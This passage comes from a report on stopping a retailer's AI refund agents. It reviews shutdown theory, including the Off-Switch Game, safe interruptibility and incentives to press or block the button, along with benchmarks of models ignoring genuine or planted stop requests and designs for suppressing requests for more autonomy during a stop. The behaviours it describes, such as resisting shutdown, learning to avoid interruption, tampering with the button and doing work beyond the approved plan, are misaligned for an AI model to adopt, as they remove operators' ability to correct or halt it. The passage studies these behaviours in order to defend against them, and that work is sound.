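The retailer should name the people who may stop everything and let each of them do it without anyone else's approval. If each is reachable 90% of the time, a retailer with only one such person has nobody available 10% of the time. With three, that falls to 0.1% if their absences are unrelated. Absences can coincide, for example when all three are in a management meeting with their phones off, so a rota should keep at least one of them free at any hour. At least one should also work outside the teams that run the agents. Perez points out that whoever profits from a system's operation may have no incentive to interrupt it, and a refunds manager with a target for processing times is in that position.

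The stop should accept orders only from a personal account that the holder unlocks with a physical security key, never from a chat message, email or phone call. It has to work even when the company's ordinary login system is down, which may require a separate control panel with its own copy of the list of authorised people. These checks should take seconds, because a five-minute delay costs £1,200 in duplicates.

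Attackers may also target the switch itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. The retailer should therefore alert every authorised person whenever anyone changes the list of names or the software that reads the flag.

Legal scholars use the phrase "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. The head of operations risks becoming one, blamed for lost sales after a false stop and for lost money after a late one. A written rule offers some protection, because a reviewer can judge the decision by whether the evidence at 14:00 met the rule, rather than by whether the agents later turned out to be at fault. The log should record who stopped the agents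 and when, and the reasons can be added after the incident is over. Only people who use the switch without reasonable cause should be disciplined.

The arithmetic justifies this protection as much as fairness does. If the right threshold is 20%, four out of five stops made exactly at that threshold will prove unnecessary. A company that punishes people for those stops will teach them to wait until they are certain, and on Tuesday every extra half hour costs £7,200.

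## Whether an AI system will accept being stopped

When the gateway starts refusing payments at 14:00, the refund agent receives the refusals as text, and its response depends partly on the model. It might report that payments are off and keep suggesting refund amounts, or it might send request after request in search of a route that still works. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the four-part definition that Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

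The usual argument for expecting resistance is that a system can do little towards almost any goal after it is shut down, so staying on helps it pursue that goal. The argument does not assume a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad replies that the argument considers one goal at a time. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on can serve one while defeating another. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about resistance, but it does not show how likely resistance is.

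Researchers have tried to specify formally when an AI system will accept being stopped. They describe systems as having preferences, which means only that the systems' choices follow a ranking of outcomes, whether or not the systems have feelings.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can take an action whose value to the human is U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. At the retailer, acting at once resembles autonomy level 3 and waiting resembles level 2.

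A robot that doesn't wait has to rely on its average estimate, written E[U]. It acts if the average is positive and switches itself off otherwise, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). A human who knows U and chooses correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

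E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, because the human's decision gives it information about U.

Suppose the robot believes that an action will gain 10 with probability 0.9 and lose 5 with probability 0.1.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.
- Waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0.
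- Waiting for an overseer who errs 20% of the time is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 7.1.

The error-prone overseer blocks one good action in five, which loses 1.8 in value, and prevents losses of only 0.4. A robot acting in the human's interest would therefore bypass this overseer. In this example, waiting is better only if the overseer errs less than about 5% of the time.

Other beliefs give different results.

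| What the robot believes | Act at once | Wait for a perfect overseer | Wait for one who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 50% chance of +10, 50% chance of −5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −100 | −1.0 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

A robot has good reason to defer even to a careless overseer when it is very unsure or when a mistake could do serious harm. It loses that reason when it is confident and expects mistakes to do little harm, as with £38 refunds. Fifty approvals without changes would make the refund agent more confident, which matters for its proposal to handle larger sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of its action's value to the human will defer only to a human who always chooses correctly.

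They do not regard this as a flaw in every case. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. The difficulty is that the system itself judges whether its overseer is competent. A system that judged the head of operations by results would count an error rate of 80%, because four out of five stops made at the 20% threshold turn out to be unnecessary.

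The game also assumes that the human judges the particular action. If the human's choice is unrelated to U, being switched off gives the system no information about the action, and waiting never beats the better of the other two options. An organisation-wide stop is fairly close to this case. When the head of operations halts 40 agents without looking at any one refund, the stop is only weak evidence about whether the next refund is good.

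Later work relaxes some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original game's simple models of the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs or errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a robot with a fallible overseer will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

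They also find a problem in how developers collect people's preferences. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may choose differently the next time, and the system then treats the inconsistency as irrational. A clerk who can't weigh a loyal customer's goodwill against the returns policy might approve a refund on Monday and reject an identical one on Tuesday. A system that learned from those decisions would have less reason to defer to her, although she made no mistake.

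### Learners that avoid interruption

A system can also learn to avoid interruption without reasoning about its overseer. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person who only wants to keep it dry shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

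An AI system can also learn to cause stops rather than prevent them. For example, if a stop spared the refund agent a penalty for slow work, a version that learned from rewards might learn to get itself stopped.

One of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs uses an even simpler world. An agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step on a route where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 on a route where they can't. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the first route is worth 2 in total and the second 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75, and the agent does best by always taking the second route, where no one can stop it.

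Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as part of the task. A learner is "safely interruptible" if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next:

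Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning doesn't use the action the agent was forced to take next, so interruptions don't distort its estimates. Sarsa uses the forced action in its estimates, but a simple modification makes it safely interruptible too.

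The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, and constant interruption could prevent that. Pressing the stop button therefore works only with some probability at first, and that probability rises towards certainty over time. A retailer can't accept a button that works only some of the time while the agent is still learning.

The result also doesn't cover the methods most relevant to language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient learners, which adjust behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward, are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this family. The same paper uses a simplified version of Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, and warns that this version can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption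 is coming. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that when several agents learn together, interruptions may change the joint behaviour they learn.

A model that doesn't learn while it works can't pick up this habit from the stop itself. But a vendor might train the next version on the retailer's logs, in which every task stopped at 14:00 looks like a failure. The retailer should at least label those tasks so that the vendor knows why they ended. Deleting them isn't a safe solution, because removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong point out.

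### Incentives to press or block the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing a system that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems suggest that these three conditions conflict.

As Thorstad describes the set-up, the system can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Thornley makes six assumptions about the system. Most are standard in decision theory, such as that its preferences aren't circular and that it favours a higher chance of a better outcome. The sixth is that it cares only about the results of its choice, not about whether it interfered with the button.

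Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the system and shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button if the system leaves it alone. Leaving it alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If interfering cuts the chance of a press to 5%, interfering is worth 9.7, so the system interferes. If the two values were reversed, the system would press the button itself. Thornley's first theorem establishes this for any preference between staying on and shutting down, however slight. Benavoli and colleagues summarise a further result, that a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

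Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, a system could generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down when asked. A system that cares about following instructions would violate the sixth assumption, because it would mind having interfered with the button after being told to stop. An emphatic request is also evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, as in the Off-Switch Game.

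This is a good reply to the claim that useful systems must resist shutdown, but it leaves open whether training reliably produces systems with the dog's preferences. Thorstad is disputing the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could turn it off, and he accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The retailer has to worry about those situations too, since an agent that poses no threat to humanity could still resist shutdown and keep paying duplicates.

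One attempt to avoid the theorem's conclusion drops the assumption that a system can rank every pair of outcomes. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad reviews, trained simple agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in the time it has but gains nothing by getting more. In small grid games, the agents collected nearly the maximum number of coins for each length and chose between lengths roughly at random.

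Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference about when its run ends performs worse. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent chooses the short game about half the time, even if the longer one offers far more coins. Similarly, a refund agent with no such preference would have no reason to resist being stopped, but it might also quit with most of its queue unprocessed.

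### Ranking the stop above every task

Any finite penalty for ignoring a stop can be too small. Suppose a system loses 100 points for ignoring a stop and gains one point for each refund it pays. It will obey if there are 99 refunds in the queue, but carry on if there are 101. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points only raises the threshold to 10,000 refunds.

Benavoli and colleagues would instead give the stop lexical priority. The system first compares its options by whether they obey the stop, and considers refunds only when choosing between options that are equal in that respect, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when the first letters are the same. No number of refunds can then outweigh a stop. Mathematically, this means abandoning the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value.

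The ranking also has to depend on what the person says. The system must rank shutting down first when told to shut down, and staying on first when told not to. A system that always ranked shutdown first would always have a reason to cause its own shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues say this solves the shutdown problem in theory, but they concede that a system would find such preferences hard to learn from data about people's choices, so specifying the right ranking does not ensure that a trained model will follow it. Giving the stop order absolute priority also makes mistakes about the order more serious. If "stop" means "do nothing more", an agent stopped just after paying a refund will leave it unrecorded, so the order has to include reaching a safe state. Anyone who can forge the order can also halt the agent, whatever it is doing. Perez, who reviewed this literature for his study of stopping,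 finds real progress on the problem of systems resisting shutdown but no robust solution.

### A system whose main goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving a system the primary goal of being shut down, and a secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't achieve that. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any dangerous ability could get out and press the shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as the developer can make it. A developer worried about unrestricted internet access could, for example, set up a public web page that shuts the system down when the system visits it.

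Conitzer offers an informal proof that this would prevent dangerous systems, if four things are true of every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, developers never reach the dangerous level. Conitzer calls them rather strong, and the fourth depends on people, since a company might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. He also worries that a system might waste effort looking for the button, or find it only after people had come to depend on the system's work.

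Training could also defeat the plan. A system has to take steps towards shutdown before it is shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that a system which comes to treat those steps as rewarding in themselves may prefer to stay on and keep taking them.

The proposal is a failsafe for a system that proves more capable than its developers expected, but it would be a poor way to control a refund agent. An agent whose goal was to be shut down could send duplicate refunds to get the head of operations to use the switch.

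### What tests of models show

The theory describes what an idealised system would do, and language models may not behave like one. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven recent models on real and benchmark programming work. They inserted a stop request at ten different points in recorded agent sessions and noted how each model responded. They used six versions of the request and 50 sessions from each of three collections, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The study counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

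The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software bugs (the SWE-bench Verified benchmark), 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The table gives results for the command-line tasks, where most models did worst. The last column gives results for 32 stop requests that Biyani and colleagues hid in files and query results the agent read during its work. An agent should ignore those, because anyone could have written them.

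| Model | Did not comply, with a signature check | Did not comply, without one | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

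A model that can't check who sent a request risks either obeying planted requests or ignoring genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most requests of both kinds, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed no planted requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. The signature check reduced non-compliance for most models. The comparison is rough, because the runs without a check used only 300 responses per model on each benchmark.

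In the developer conversations, however, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some responses put the task first or claimed that it was nearly finished, and a few treated a warning about the budget as a reason to hurry. On the software bugs, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. A second model sorted these explanations into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that they do not establish the motive.

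The wording of the request also affected compliance. In all three collections, non-compliance was lowest when the model was told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. With a plain request to stop, Qwen failed to comply 18% of the time in the developer conversations. The retailer should therefore tell its agents that their payment tasks are cancelled, and include a signature they can check.

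These figures may not carry over to refunds. The benchmark tests replayed recordings without executing the models' commands, so they measured only what a model tried to do next. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and outside judges found the benchmark tests easier to recognise as tests than those built from developers' conversations.

Older results were more alarming, but they depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Thorstad reports that in a test of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 carried on past an announced shutdown in most runs, and that the most explicit instructions to comply cut this to 2% or less. *The Shadow Self* (2026) studied the broader problem of agents making unprovoked choices that conflict with human values. It found that such choices were common among 21 agents in harmless scenarios, though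 the rates varied substantially with the context and the agent's assigned persona. This is evidence that problems can begin without an attacker, but the study does not measure how often agents resist being stopped.

Even if each agent rarely ignores a stop, the chance that at least one will do so rises with the number of agents. If each of the retailer's 40 agents independently ignored a stop 1% of the time, there would be a 33% chance that at least one carried on. At 3.6%, the chance would be 77%. Agents built on the same model would probably fail together, so failures would be less frequent but could involve many agents at once.

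### A stop that needs no cooperation

A stop message can also halt the wrong agents. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park placed stop messages in web pages to test whether they would halt agents carrying out harmful tasks. Every message they tried halted agents doing legitimate work. Whether an agent halted depended strongly on the underlying model and partly on chance. They made sure that the agents saw the message, so the method would probably do worse in practice.

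The stop must therefore work even if every model ignores it, so the retailer enforces it at the gateway and the payment system. A model that carries on after 14:00 can still send requests, but it cannot issue refunds.

In the Off-Switch Game the robot can disable its switch, and in Thornley's set-up the system can make a press less likely. A designer can remove those options by restricting access. None of the 40 agents should be able to change the flag, the gateway's code, the credential service or the list of people who may order a stop. The refund agent doesn't need such access, but an agent that writes or deploys the company's software might already have it. The retailer should check that agent first, because it could end the stop even while trying to help, by repairing a gateway that seemed to be refusing payments by mistake.

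Corrigibility is still worth having, because staff have less reason to distrust suggestions from a model that accepts being stopped. The retailer can measure whether its agents accept a stop by running a drill and counting the payment requests each agent makes after receiving the notice. One or two may be ordinary retries, but an agent that is still sending them half an hour later should not get its permissions back without an explanation.

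An agent without access to the switch can affect the stop only through the recommendations it can still write at level 1, because the people who read them control the switch.

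## What the system may still recommend while it is stopped

A ceiling of 1 lets the retailer's agents keep writing recommendations, so refund desk staff still receive text from them after 14:00, and they need most of it. During a stop, the system may report on its halted work, advise people on cases they are handling and warn them of harm. It may not propose that they give it more autonomy, because it would be asking them to loosen their control while they are still finding out what went wrong.

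| Class of output | Example on Tuesday | During the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Report on halted work | "Order 4417: £38 paid at 13:59, order not yet marked as refunded" | Goes to the refund desk |
| Advice on a case a person will handle | "Order 4502: suggested refund £120. The warehouse has the item" | Goes to the refund desk |
| Warning | "The supplier recalled this kettle at 15:10, and it is still on sale" | Goes at once to the person on duty |
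| Proposal to expand autonomy | "Allow refunds of up to £200 without review?" | The software does not produce it |

The system's warnings must cover any harm that the stop itself is causing. The agent that takes recalled products off sale can't act at a ceiling of 1, but it can still tell a person which product to remove. The refund agent may also warn that the backlog will pass 2,400 at 19:00. Without these warnings, the person who decides how long the stop lasts would not know what harm it is doing. To keep warnings from becoming pressure to lift the stop, each should state a fact that staff can check in another system's records, and should be repeated only if the figures get much worse. No warning should include a button that restores an agent's permissions.

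One message can contain items from several classes. In *Autonomous Agents That "Just Handle It" Create More Work, Not Less*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer describes asking an agent for a plan to repair a gateway. The agent added changes to a settings file outside the project, and made them once the developer had approved the plan as a whole. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, agreed that approving a plan should not mean approving extra work that the model added to it. The retailer's software should therefore classify each item in a message separately. If a report on halted refunds ends with a line about raising the limit to £200, the software should remove that line and send the rest.

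### The test for an expansion

One question identifies a proposal to expand autonomy: if a person accepted it, would this let the system do more without a person?

The check for whether a proposal would give the system more autonomy has to assume that the stop is over. During the stop, the refund agent's effective level for a £120 refund is min(2, 3, 1) = 1 before acceptance and min(3, 3, 1) = 1 afterwards, so a check that used the current ceiling would find no difference and let every proposal through. With the normal ceiling of 3, the level rises from 2 to 3. A rise from 1 to 2 also counts because software would then make a payment that a member of staff makes today. The system may still propose doing less on its own, such as asking for approval above £30 instead of £50.

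An ordinary permission request can also include an offer to expand the system's autonomy, such as "don't ask again". In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code asks before running a project's tests, and the developer can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin the same way, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", or "No". In auto mode, a separate model reviews actions in the developer's place. A plain "Yes" allows only one action, while the two longer answers also change how later actions are approved. During a stop, the ceiling would make "Yes" ineffective, and the software should remove the longer answers.

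Any increase in a spending limit is an expansion, however small or brief. Even a rise from £50 to £55 for one afternoon lets the agent pay some refunds that would otherwise need approval. A proposal to lower the limit for new customers and raise it for loyal ones also counts, because it would let the system do something alone that it couldn't do before.

Requests for new tools need more care. A tool that cancels courier bookings plainly expands what the agent can do. Looking up a parcel changes nothing by itself, but the lookup can send data to an outside site, and a tool labelled "read only" may also alter records. The simplest rule during a stop is to suppress every request for a new tool. The agent can still report that it has no courier record for an order, and a member of staff can look it up.

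Ending the stop would return all 40 agents to their saved levels, so a request to end it is the largest expansion the system could propose. A request from the agent for only its own release is also an expansion. The agent may report evidence relevant to the decision, such as the absence of new duplicates in the payment company's records since 14:01.

Proposals can also arrive through another agent. Suppose the refund agent passes its idea to an agent that writes the managers' daily summary, which then recommends a £200 limit. The test covers the whole system, so it applies regardless of which agent wrote the recommendation or would gain from it. Tracing the proposal's origin is harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, inside a sub-agent, the instruction from the agent in charge replaces the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore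 checks each task when it is delegated, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice. The retailer's software should label each proposal with its origin, so that a proposal passed between agents isn't mistaken for a person's request.

If a manager asks the agent whether its limit is too low, the agent's answer is not a self-proposed expansion, because the manager began the exchange. The agent can cite its record of 50 approvals without a correction, but the reply should have no "accept" button.

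### Suppressing the £200 proposal, step by step

Suppose an ordinary program counts consecutive approvals and prompts the model to draft a proposal when the count reaches 50. The retailer can then enforce the rule in that program and in the service that stores settings, without relying on the model.

| Step | What the software does | What happens to the £200 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the stop flag before generating any proposal, and treats an unreadable flag as a stop | At 14:05 the program finds 50 approvals, reads the flag and sees that the stop is on |
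| 2 | Generates no proposal | The model never receives the request to write the panel |
| 3 | Withdraws proposals already on display and disables their "accept" buttons | Had the panel appeared at 13:58, it would read "withdrawn: organisation stop" from 14:00 |
| 4 | Rejects acceptance through any other interface | A manager who presses "accept" in an email sent at 13:58 gets an error, and the limit stays at £50 |
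| 5 | Freezes the approval counts that trigger proposals | The count stays at 50, however many suggested amounts staff use |
| 6 | Logs what it suppressed, for reviewers | One entry gives the time, the agent, the limit it would have sought and the 50 approvals |
| 7 | Keeps no queue for release | No panel appears when the stop ends |

The log records the trigger because there is no finished panel to record. It should contain only one entry per proposal, since a program that checked every minute would otherwise write 300 identical entries by 19:00. The log should have no "accept" button and send no notifications, or it would become another way to deliver the proposal. Unlike a queue, it cannot turn an entry back into a live proposal. Whether the 50 approvals still count after the incident is a decision for the restart.

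These steps work on proposals that the software can recognise, but a model could still write "refunds like this rarely need review" beside a suggested amount. The retailer can instruct its agents not to do this and have a second model check their text, but that model will miss some cases. Anthropic reports that the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A sentence missed at the retailer does limited damage, because it has no button and a person would have to open the settings page to act on it.

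### Why hiding the banner is not enough

If a designer hides the £200 panel only on the screen, the proposal will still exist on the server, and a manager could accept it from an old browser tab, a phone notification or an email.

Partial blocks are easy to create by accident. GitHub lets an organisation disable the mode that lets its Copilot agent act without asking. The block covers a setting in VS Code and the broadest options in the command-line tool, but not individual options such as the one that allows all tools. Azure SRE Agent's check does not depend on what the screen offers. According to Microsoft, a standard user who creates a scheduled task through the API, the interface that other programs use, cannot select a mode above the agent's global mode. The retailer's equivalent belongs in the settings service. While the flag is on, the service should refuse any change made by accepting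 a proposal.

A system can also treat a lack of response as approval. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes a timeout after which an agent that has had no answer can continue, skip the action or cancel it. That setting applies to single actions, but if the retailer's proposals had a similar timeout set to "continue", hiding the panel would let them take effect because nobody could see them to refuse.

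Permissions can also survive in old sessions. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that a new session in Anthropic's Claude Cowork starts without earlier permissions, but an old session keeps its permissions if the user returns to it. An acceptance from 13:59 could persist in the same way, so the gateway has to check the flag regardless of the permissions a session has stored.

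Hiding the banner would also leave the approval count running. Eight people who pay 240 refunds an hour with the agent's suggestions will handle 1,200 by 19:00. If the program treated each unchanged amount as an approval, the count would reach 1,250, mostly from people trying to clear a backlog. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

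Long runs of approvals can also occur when nobody judges the individual cases. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. If the refund desk accepted 93% of suggestions at random, it would have about a 91% chance of approving at least 50 in a row somewhere among 1,200 refunds. The log should still record corrections while the count is frozen, so that the freeze doesn't hide evidence that the agent is suggesting wrong amounts.

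Some designs skip the proposal and learn from what people approve. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, two update an agent's permissions from the user's decisions without letting the user prevent or reverse the update. Such a system has no proposal to suppress, so the kill switch has to freeze the learning.

### When a person raises a setting unprompted

At 14:20 the refunds team leader opens the settings page and raises the agent's limit from £50 to £200, without any suggestion from the system. The rule allows this because it restricts only the system's proposals. The software saves the new limit, but the effective level stays at 1.

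Edge Delta's *Guardrails*, the manual for a set of AI agents that help run a company's software, describes the same behaviour. An administrator can freeze all the agents at a read-only level and still change their saved levels. The changes take effect when the freeze ends.

Whoever ends the stop may not know that a saved change has raised the limit to £200, so the software should list the change for the people who decide on the restart. The retailer could instead refuse all increases until the stop is over, but a team leader who found the page locked might look for a way round it.

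The software can't determine what prompted a person to enter an increase, because a team leader who saw the panel at 13:58 and typed in £200 at 14:20 leaves the same record as one who had the idea independently. But it can compare each increase with the proposals it withdrew or suppressed, and flag any match for a reviewer.

### How products invite wider automation

Products commonly offer wider automation on the same screen where a user approves a single action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that deployed products most commonly reduce prompts by offering a permanent "always allow". It also rates this method worst for long-term security, because each click lets the agent do more without approval.

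VS Code defaults to "Allow Once" for terminal commands, web requests and file access. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that a menu beside that option offers wider choices, including "Always Allow", which the editor saves for future sessions. GitHub describes similar options in Copilot's command-line tool. Edge Delta gives administrators an acceptance rate, and its manual calls a high rate over a meaningful number of decisions "the signal that a domain is ready to move up a rung". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode was an exception in mid-2026, when Michael and Roesner tested it and found no way to approve its actions in advance.

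Users have an understandable reason to accept proposals for more autonomy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts automatic approval as a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analyses, and explains that some users turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Cursor's Auto-review feature is one response to this problem, and Gomes and McPeak's announcement describes it as making autonomy "more like a dial than a switch". Adjustable autonomy suits everyday work, but during a stop the system should not invite anyone to increase it.

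No vendor appears to document what happens to these invitations during an organisation-wide stop. Edge Delta comes closest, with a freeze that holds agents one rung below the level at which they make recommendations. This is stricter than the retailer's ceiling of 1, but the manual's description of the freeze doesn't cover the acceptance rate or the signal to move up. Edge Delta defines that rate as the share of requests "a human did not reject". If the software follows this wording, requests that expire unanswered during a freeze count as accepted. If people approved 70 requests, rejected 10 and let 20 expire, the rate would be 90%, although they approved only 87.5% of the 80 they decided.

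Claude Code has several of the necessary parts. Anthropic documents a company-wide setting that makes Claude Code hide the always-allow choices, stop saving new rules and ignore the rules developers have already saved. Another setting removes auto mode. Microsoft says that if someone bars a tool from automatic approval in VS Code, the prompt for that tool no longer offers that option. These are standing policies, and although an administrator could turn on the Claude Code settings in an emergency, running sessions check for central changes only once an hour.

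Kill switches from other vendors address different problems. Okta's stops an agent from getting new tokens, and ServiceNow's deals with triggers that start an agent too often. Two small vendors cover something closer to this section's subject. CognitiveCart sells software that lets AI agents buy from online shops. Its *Kill-Switch* turns off "AI-generated nudges" as well as automated checkout, but the nudges belong to a feature that detects behavioural intent, and the page does not mention proposals for more autonomy. AthenAI's *Approvals, control, and the kill switch* lists a full kill switch and automatic approval rules as "coming soon" but does not explain how the two would interact.

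The retailer can build the seven steps into its own software, but it should ask the vendor of each agent it buys how to turn the invitations off centrally. It can then test the answer in a drill by leaving an "always allow" prompt open when the stop begins and pressing the prompt's button afterwards. Microsoft advises administrators who test such controls to check what runs and what needs approval, as well as the agent's response.

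## Why the system's proposals for more autonomy should be suppressed

Suppressing the refund agent's £200 proposal has drawbacks. The proposal may be right, staff would welcome anything that shortened their queue, and a manager who never sees the panel can't consider the proposal. The reasons for suppressing it anyway concern consistency, the evidence behind the proposal, authority, pressure on staff and the system's own incentives. They are not equally strong, and some support only a disabled button.

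No published study appears to have tested the rule directly, so the case for it is inferred from research on permission prompts, persuasion and access control. Most participants in that research were programmers or members of the public, rather than refund clerks in the middle of an incident. A direct test would put staff through a simulated stop, show the proposal to a random half of them, and compare what each group accepted and the losses that followed.

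### A proposal that nobody can act on

Suppose the panel does appear at 14:05 and a clerk presses "accept". The ceiling still stops the agent from paying a £120 refund. The software may discard the clerk's answer, which makes the button misleading. Or it may save the answer and apply it when the stop ends. This is more dangerous, because the refund agent would resume with four times its old limit.

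In badly built software, an answer given after a stop might even take effect at once. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design rules for the software around a model, describes a fault in which someone presses "Allow" on a request that stayed on screen after a stop, and the blocked step runs. Under Joshi's rule, a stop withdraws every open request, and the software refuses any later answer. The software also tells the model that nobody turned the request down, because otherwise the agent's record would show a refusal that no person made. Joshi reports that the rule passed its tests, but only in Joshi's own program.

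Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses the same problem by numbering each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, creating version 42, and the gateway rejects the old order. By this logic, an acceptance of a panel written at 13:58 belongs to a version of the refund agent's authority that ended at 14:00. Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker and does not claim the results extend to other fields.

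However, the consistency argument justifies only partial suppression. The retailer lets a team leader enter £200 at 14:20, which also leaves a dormant change. Consistency requires that "accept" do nothing during the stop, but it doesn't justify hiding the agent's reasoning, which might help people plan the restart.

### What 50 approvals establish

The panel offers one piece of evidence, which is that people approved the last 50 larger refunds without a correction. If people correct a share p of the agent's suggestions, and the cases are independent, the chance of 50 approvals in a row is (1 − p)^50. The usual 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

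(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

If the true correction rate were any higher, a run this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

But the retailer cares about errors, and reviewers correct only the ones they notice. If they catch a share c of the errors, the bound on the error rate is 5.8% ÷ c. If they catch half, the bound is about 11.6%, or one refund in nine.

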